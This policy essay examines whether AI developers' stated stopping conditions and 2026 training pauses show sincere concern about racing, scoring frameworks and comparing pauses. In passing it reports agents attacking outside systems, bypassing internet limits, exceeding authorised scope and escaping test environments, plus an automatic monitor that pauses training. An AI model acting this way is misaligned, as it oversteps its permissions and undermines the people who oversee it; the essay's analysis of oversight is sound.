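Amodei gave a reason to worry in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that because AI could eventually help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Zuckerberg made a milder version of this argument when he said that a lead of months can compound.

If AI doubles in capability every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI starts improving itself and doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Someone who expects this to happen soon can sensibly worry about a gap that would have been unimportant in 2023, even if the gap in months hasn't changed.

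The argument doesn't always justify going faster. If the first country to reach self-improving AI wins, and America is 12 months ahead, it could delay by six months and still get there first. A defender can answer that measurements of the lead are unreliable, or that China may have a secret project, so America needs a wide margin. That is reasonable, but someone who wants a nine-month margin should still be willing to give up three months of a 12-month lead.

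The advantage might also be less decisive than people fear. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies could soon wipe out any lead. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI.

A speaker who relies on a decisive lead has to accept that America's own AI would be extremely dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that an AI able to put one country in charge of the world might end up in charge itself. In the delay formula, "own risk" rises along with the danger of losing, and each month of preparation may become more valuable too.

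The speaker also has to consider how China would react. Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten infers much the same from China's apparent willingness to stay a year or two behind while it focuses on applying AI. If they are right, an all-out American effort could persuade China to start racing.

Amodei accepts that self-improving AI would be dangerous in American hands too, which is why he wants to limit it. Sacks can't easily use the decisive-lead defence, because in August 2025 he wrote that the "doomers" had been wrong to predict that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. If he was right, a lead of a few months won't decide who dominates the world, and America could give up some of it.

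## Under what conditions have developers said they would stop?

A company that builds dangerous AI only because of its rivals should be able to say what would change its mind. Under the replacement argument, it might stop if no rival could build a comparable system soon, if the nearest rival were more careful, or if rivals would stop too. A company that uses the argument sincerely should be willing to stop, or at least reconsider, if one of these conditions is met. It loses little by saying so in advance, because it would want to stop then anyway. A company that means to continue whatever happens has good reason to say nothing, or to promise to stop only under conditions that will never occur.

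A stopping condition is a stated circumstance in which a developer says it would pause, stop or hand over its work. Outsiders can hold the developer to it if it has five marks:

- An observable trigger: people outside the company can find out whether it has happened. "If our model can break into a bank's network unaided" is observable, and "if AI becomes too dangerous" isn't.
- A named judge: the developer says who decides that the trigger has happened, and preferably picks someone who doesn't profit from the answer.
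- A definite action: "we will train nothing larger" is definite, while "we will take appropriate steps" could mean anything.
- No escape clause that rivals can set off: the promise still holds when a competitor is careless or close behind.
- Notice of withdrawal: the developer promises to announce it if it drops or weakens the condition.

A developer who sincerely makes the race argument will find it hard to promise to stop without an exception, because the argument supports continuing when rivals are close and careless. Wanting an exception therefore doesn't make the developer insincere. But a promise that lapses whenever such rivals appear may never bind anyone during a race. So when a company insists on an exception, it matters a great deal who has to show that it applies.

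### The promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter's assist clause therefore committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This fits the replacement argument well, because a company that builds AGI on the grounds that others would be less careful has no reason to continue once someone equally careful is about to succeed.

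OpenAI promised a definite action that would be extremely expensive, since it would be giving up just as AGI was about to become valuable. It made no exception for what other rivals might do.

The trigger is much weaker. OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can observe such a chance, and experts disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that OpenAI could probably always find one who put it below half. The other project also has to get close "before we do". If OpenAI and two rivals were all close to AGI at the same time, none of them would be clearly first, and OpenAI could keep competing in the kind of race it had worried about.

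OpenAI didn't name anyone to judge whether a rival is "value-aligned". Presumably its own leaders would decide, and they might set a high bar because accepting a rival would mean winding up their own business. Less than a year before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they would hardly have considered Google DeepMind value-aligned.

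In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles for OpenAI and left out the assist clause. He came closest to it when he wrote that he expected "periods" in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a pause, but he didn't say what would start one. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but gave no reason for omitting the clause.

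OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor clearly stood by its oldest stopping condition, the Charter clause that commits it to step aside for a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. The Charter may also have some legal weight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, points out that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion in 2025, they required, among other things, that the new company adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

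### Promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first major safety framework, meaning a policy that ties a developer's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities it measures in its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of capability and promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

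These rules were precise enough for Anthropic to detect a three-day breach, which a vague promise would not have allowed. In October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months because, it said, three months led to rushed testing.

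The pause was never quite automatic, though. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would first "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The original 2023 version also let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to regulate.

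Meanwhile the promise to pause had spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

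The promise the companies made in Seoul has no exception for rivals, so on paper it is stricter than anything Anthropic had promised. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so how much the promise restrains a company depends on the framework it writes for itself.

### How a rival can cancel the promise

Several of the frameworks companies published in 2025 contained exceptions. Google DeepMind wrote in February that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If a model came close to a dangerous capability and the safeguards weren't ready, the company's plan "may" involve putting development on hold.

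That same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. But a risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If Meta's new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but a competitor had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could use the replacement argument to claim that its own model didn't uniquely enable anything.

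OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a stronger rule. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI is to stop further development once it judges that a model has reached "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI also allows itself an exception. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This is the most carefully written exception of the group, because a release is public and OpenAI has to disclose when it uses the exception.

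Even so, such exceptions can cause the problem they are meant to prevent. Imagine five companies whose safeguards rate 9, 8, 7, 7 and 2 out of ten. If each may lower its safeguards to just above those of its laxest rival, the four careful companies can all end up at 3. OpenAI's requirement not to raise the overall risk should prevent this, but each company could truthfully say that its own change made little difference, just as each of Glover's bandits could say about taking a single bean from a bowl.

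The Preparedness Framework also didn't specify what safeguards a critical model would need, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI promised in August 2026 to update the framework but still hadn't done so when it rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking that September.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published a shorter document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A company that breaks the framework it files under SB 53 risks penalties. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI left the rule about stopping development out of this document. Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, in a list reprinted by thezvi, complains that Anthropic's framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally.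 If both critics are right, the companies' strongest promises are in the documents that are hardest to enforce.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and set numerical limits. For example, a model had to lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. An outsider could check that, although a limit of one lie in two is remarkably generous. But these limits decided whether xAI would deploy a model. They gave it no reason to stop training larger ones.

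In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that could run away from it. He made no exception for cases where rivals kept going. But he didn't explain how Microsoft would recognise such a system, and engineers can disagree for a long time about whether a model could escape.

### Anthropic ties restraint to its lead

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready. The latest version (3.4, effective 8 July 2026) explains that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for,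 so it gave up the promise based on what it expected its rivals to do.

The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations if others don't. An appendix describes when competitors' behaviour would require the company to hold back. The last row of the table is based on what the appendix leaves out.

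| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
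| A careless competitor is close, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The promises apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. It defines these mainly by whether they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI wouldn't cross this threshold merely by keeping progress steady while other sources dried up.

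The appendix is a better answer to "what would change your mind?" than the pledge it replaced. Anthropic promises restraint if no rival is close, which would make step 1 of the replacement argument false, or if its rivals are careful, which would make step 2 false. Someone who sincerely believed the argument would write something like this.

But a company could write the same thing if it wanted a promise it would never have to keep. By Amodei's own figures, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The promise to match the others no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. That leaves the last row, the situation people usually mean by a race.

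The burden of proof makes this worse, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence but may continue without any. It admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. It could have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was close. Lifland's plan for an American pause does put the burden on continuing, since companies would resume only if talks with China failed.

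Calvin counts the rewrite against Anthropic because it dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. That is fair, but Anthropic also increased outside scrutiny. It now publishes regular risk reports and asks outside experts to publish criticisms of them. A trust independent of the founders approves the choice of reviewers, whose criticisms can embarrass the company but who have no power to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

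Anthropic publishes each change on or before the day it takes effect, and more changes may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework covering both the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models. However, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets, not "hard commitments".

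### "We would stop"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gave a much simpler condition. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

He made no exception for China, although he had just warned against letting authoritarian states build AI first. Making no exception is reasonable, because an AI that nobody can control is no safer in American hands than in Chinese ones. If he means it, competition from rivals would not be a sufficient reason for Anthropic to continue.

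The problem with this condition is that it depends on what the people who run Anthropic believe. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be safe, or why he expects to find out if he is wrong. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that people who have built a company worth more than a trillion dollars on a belief may be slow to notice evidence against it.

The word "possible" also sets a low bar for continuing. Someone who thought Anthropic's next model had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe could still think it possible to build AI safely. On a literal reading, Amodei would have no duty to stop in that case. He may have meant something stricter, but he could have said what evidence would change his mind. For example, he could have said how many failed attempts to train deception out of a model would persuade him that the methods don't work.

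Altman and Brockman published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit could work as a stopping condition if someone set a number, measured systems against it and decided who could raise it.

### In defence of vague promises

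One good reason for developers not to be too precise about when they would stop is that they often guess wrong about what will be dangerous. In his April 2026 principles, Altman recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about publishing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and called this "a misplaced worry". A company that had promised to stop at GPT-2's level would have stopped unnecessarily.

Under Anthropic's first policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own were a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the levels of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further tests instead.

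A trigger can also become harder to observe as models improve. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the old system just as it was about to restrict the company, Anthropic could say that a threshold nobody can measure wasn't much use, and both could be right.

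Outsiders have the same difficulty with smaller changes. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that had to meet the standard. The company said that the threats in question didn't warrant such protection, which may be true, but the change also came at a convenient time for the company.

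If triggers go out of date, the sensible remedy is to have someone independent update them. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. This supports flexible triggers overseen by a strong judge, but the frameworks mostly let the company judge its own.

The other defence is that a company that keeps its promise alone may hand the lead to someone careless. This is a serious objection to an unlimited pause, but a company can limit what it promises. Suppose it agreed to train nothing larger for two months if the UK's AI Security Institute found that its model could attack a company network unaided, unless the institute found the same ability in a less protected rival. It would also agree to give 90 days' notice of any change to the promise. A company with a three-month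 lead could keep this promise and probably still be ahead. It would also be relying on an outsider's findings about its rivals rather than on its own fears.

Critics can also discourage companies from making precise promises. Calvin could attack Anthropic for abandoning a promise because the promise was clear enough for others to tell that Anthropic had abandoned it. If companies with precise promises get most of the criticism, their lawyers will recommend vague ones.

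The table scores each condition on the five marks. A judge inside the company counts as "partly", and so does publishing new versions without promising to point out what was removed. xAI is missing because its limits applied only to deployment. None of the conditions has all five marks. All five conditions that name a judge make an exception for rivals, and the four without an exception name no judge. It is easier to promise to stop regardless of what rivals do when nobody is responsible for deciding when to stop.

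| Condition | Observable trigger | Named judge | Definite action | No escape clause for rivals | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assist clause (2018) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's policy, versions 1.0 to 2.2 (2023 to 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
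| Meta's framework (February 2025) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Suleyman on systems that could run away (December 2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amodei's "we would stop" (November 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

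## What have developers done when they had reason to stop?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Reason given | What stopped | What continued | How long | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked outside systems | Some reinforcement learning | Other training and research | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's statements |
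| OpenAI, September | An agent had got round limits on its internet access | Training, testing and some use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Indefinite | A press report of internal tests |
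| Anthropic, Mythos | Strong hacking abilities | General release | Limited access for some companies | February to June | Public release dates, and Anthropic's word for February |
| Anthropic, summer | Models had reached outside systems during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning, some hacking tests and work on new features | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic's statements and prospectus |
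| Anthropic, next model | To improve security and alignment | The start of pretraining | Other research and product releases | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essay |

### OpenAI paused, launched and paused again

On 18 August, after the July attack by a swarm of its agents, OpenAI said it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It restarted its largest planned run ten days later, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

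OpenAI also added software that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the software automatically triggers a pause, Fortune (2026) reports. This avoids a weakness of the written policies, which require an executive to decide to stop while a rival is catching up. It also causes little disruption, since it presumably interrupts only the work that raised the alert.

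On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking, the level at which its Preparedness Framework required it to stop further development. Two days later it began rolling the model out. OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to restrict Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But it had reached the clearest stopping condition it had ever written, and its next announced pause came more than three weeks later, after another incident.

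In that September pause, OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This could mean all training of those models, or only training in which they use tools such as a web browser. News reports differ on the cause of the pause. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

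It is unclear whether this pause has ended. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which outsiders can't observe. By late October the blogger thezvi was expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the pause was over or that much of OpenAI's development had continued during it. But a blogger's expectations are weak evidence.

OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by then, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Shelving a nearly ready model can be expensive because the company has already paid to train it. But if GPT-6.2 arrives within a few months, OpenAI will have lost only a few months' sales of a slightly better model.

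### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave access to around forty companies, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. An unauthorised group gained access the same day through a contractor. Anthropic says it held the model back for four months. Outsiders can confirm about two of those months, because the April announcement and the June release were public.

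The summer pause affected more of the company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, which is a more definite standard than whether managers feel ready.

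Those 150 engineers were about 3% of Anthropic's staff, which thezvi puts at 5,300 in September. Fortune says the moves began in April, so some came before the summer.

Anthropic suspended some of its tests of hacking ability too, because models had escaped from test environments. Suspending these tests can prevent accidents, but the tests are also how a company learns what a model can do, so a company that stops testing and goes on training may know less about the danger than before.

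### Was the six-week delay real?

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted by StanislavKrym). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic may extend it. At most a month of the delay could have passed when Amodei published the essay on 30 November, so part of it was still a promise.

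Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the fullest case for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start. The delay wasn't quite news either, since the October prospectus had already mentioned one. The blogger assumes it was the same delay, which fits the dates. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

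Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised a sharper doubt. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training. In that case, it might have started the next generation in January anyway.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the delay was meant to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. Despite the headline, Anthropic postponed the start of a training run and didn't interrupt one. A company that cared only about profit might wait six weeks to keep a rival from stealing its most valuable product, but so might a company that sincerely feared the race, because a thief could wipe out its lead. The delay is therefore weak evidence about which kind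 of company Anthropic is.

Even the sceptical blogger believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. American regulators don't vouch for a prospectus, as stated on the cover of Anthropic's, but investors who sue over a materially false one don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The threat of an investor lawsuit is weaker than it sounds. Investors usually sue when they have lost money, and the shares might well go up if they learned that Anthropic had never delayed its model. The company's staff are probably a better safeguard. Jacob Young, another commenter on the post, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic faked a pause to hide that it was racing ahead. Many employees would know, although many also own shares, which might discourage them from speaking up.

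According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We don't know how serious those issues were. RogerDearnaley, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving researchers is better evidence than a date on a private calendar, because a company that wanted to race would be giving up the people it needed most.

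Anthropic has to pay for most of its rented computing power whether or not it uses it, so it has good reason to use the chips reserved for pretraining for other work during the delay. If they went to other capabilities research, Anthropic gave up less by delaying, and the public gained less time. That fits Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

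Still, Anthropic's written policy didn't require this delay. The company had dropped its promise to wait in cases where a careless rival might be close.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a new model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and the wait may get longer, but it is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to require.

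Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If Anthropic finished a model that advanced the frontier every 48 days, its capability researchers would have to do without the newest one about 29% of the time. They could still use its predecessor, so the rule would deprive them only of the new model's improvements. Those may matter little for routine programming but a lot if the new model can do research the old one couldn't.

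The company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches complains that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of who used the model. The blogger compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, and one of those agents ignored an instruction in capital letters.

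Anthropic has started to let outsiders work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was there from 12 August to 29 October. An evaluator with that kind of access could compare the old training schedule with the new one and check which teams used a new model during its first 14 days. But METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and it finished before the month when pretraining was originally due to start.

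Thezvi says the companies aren't giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders could check a training schedule without publishing its details, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to keep an evaluator from confirming that a delay took place.

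### Did customers or investors leave?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports growth of 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. We can calculate revenue for each of the first two quarters from these figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | What Anthropic was holding back |
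|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | | Mythos, from February |
| April to June | About $11.6 billion | 145% | Mythos, until its general release in June |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | Riskier training and some product features |

Revenue more than doubled while the public waited for Mythos. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers.

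The summer pause may have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth that quarter, since work on new features stopped for part of it, but there are better explanations. Thezvi says that customers disliked several of that year's Claude models and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and OpenAI had cut its prices steeply in July. He thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, but OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August, so pausing alone can't explain the difference.

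Investors weren't deterred either. Anthropic held its record share sale after disclosing the training delay, and the prospectus still described the delay on the day trading began, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. In October, the month after it shelved a model and paused training, OpenAI could still seek a much higher valuation than in March.

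On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Anyone who had read the prospectus also already knew about a delay. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors were pleased about the delay.

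### Did a rival take their place?

Google was the company most likely to benefit. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Neon, which Google claimed was the leading coding agent. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's broader index that month, so Google hadn't overtaken Anthropic on every measure.

Anthropic's training delay can't explain Google's success either. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, almost four weeks before Anthropic's prospectus became public. Even if Anthropic had begun pretraining its next model in November as planned, it is very unlikely that it would have been selling that model by the end of the month. Any competitive losses from the delay will appear in 2027.

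Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This could hurt the company sooner, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. But it has some time, since Opus 5.5 won't be six months old until late March 2027, and Fable 5.2 won't be until May.

We also can't learn much about the effect of a short pause from rankings, because they change too often. Suppose first place changes hands at random, every six weeks on average. The chance of at least one change during a six-week pause is then 63%, even if pausing has no effect. If pausing doubles the rate of change, the chance is 86%. So if we started out 50% confident that pausing doubles the rate, seeing a company lose first place during such a pause should raise our confidence to only 58%.

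The August pauses are an even poorer test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training at about the same time. Each had its own reasons, but the effect was a little like an agreement, since neither held back while its closest American competitor continued at full speed.

These cases are evidence against the strong claim that a company can't pause alone, even briefly, without losing its place. Anthropic held Mythos back for months and was at or near the top in the autumn. OpenAI launched one of the best models in the world within days of restarting its largest run. A chief executive who says his company can't pause for six weeks without falling behind has to explain why it is more fragile than these two. The cases don't show what would happen if a leading developer stopped altogether, so they don't test the replacement argument.

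He could cite the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a company that loses six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks a year earlier. But six weeks without progress would also hold back twice as much new capability that safety researchers would otherwise have to keep up with.

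In all six cases the company stopped because of its own models or security, not because a rival had slowed down or fallen behind. We'd expect this from a developer that takes its "own risk" in the delay formula seriously, but also from one that wants to avoid lawsuits and stolen software. A longer pause that mostly protected the public and mostly hurt the company would distinguish these motives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet shown that it would accept such a pause alone.

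## Do those who cite the race support rules that would bind their rivals?

A company that won't accept a long pause alone might accept one if its rivals had to pause too. If rivals are its only reason to continue, it should welcome a rule that stops everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, each side prefers an enforceable deal to a race. So we can ask whether people who cite the race support binding rules, meaning obligations on all relevant developers that are backed by law or treaty and carry penalties.

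Support for a rule that binds rivals is evidence of good faith only if the rule also binds the speaker. Amodei's support for export controls on chips therefore doesn't count, because the controls mainly slow the rival, and a company that only wanted to win would support them too.

People also confuse three kinds of commitment:

- A voluntary pledge binds only those who sign it, for as long as they choose. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force.
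- A domestic law binds every developer in the country, so it answers the objection that another American lab will build the system.
- An international agreement could also answer the objection that China will.

Someone can sign every pledge while lobbying against every law, or call for a world treaty that nobody is about to sign while fighting a bill that might pass next month.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

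In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned it of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

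Abiri, a law professor, argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead gained through deregulation lasts. Abiri answers that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but estimates in months also suggest that leads are short.

The second assumption is that rules slow innovation a lot. Abiri replies that good rules often speed it up, but admits that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation and may not apply well to AI. A critic of deregulation needs only the weaker claim that the rules do little harm. The safety laws under discussion in 2025 would meet that standard if Astral Codex Ten is right that they would have shortened America's lead by about three days.

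The third assumption is that racing makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI threaten the country that builds the technology as well as its enemies.

A defender of deregulation can use Abiri's first point to argue that if dangerous abilities reach Chinese models within months anyway, an American law can only delay them. But a lead that disappears within months is little to gain from giving up safety rules, and the defender then has a strong reason to want an agreement with China.

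### Five companies and one Californian bill

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

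OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead, partly to protect America's lead. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. The bill would therefore have bound OpenAI's American rivals too, so the only race argument left against it is about competition with China.

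Anthropic's hesitation had little to do with rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei says he feared that a law written before the dangers were clear would demand pointless work and miss the real risks. He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety framework, which is much easier to amend than a law. In 2025 and early 2026 the company supported laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) that bind its rivals but don't make any developer slow down. They mostly require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

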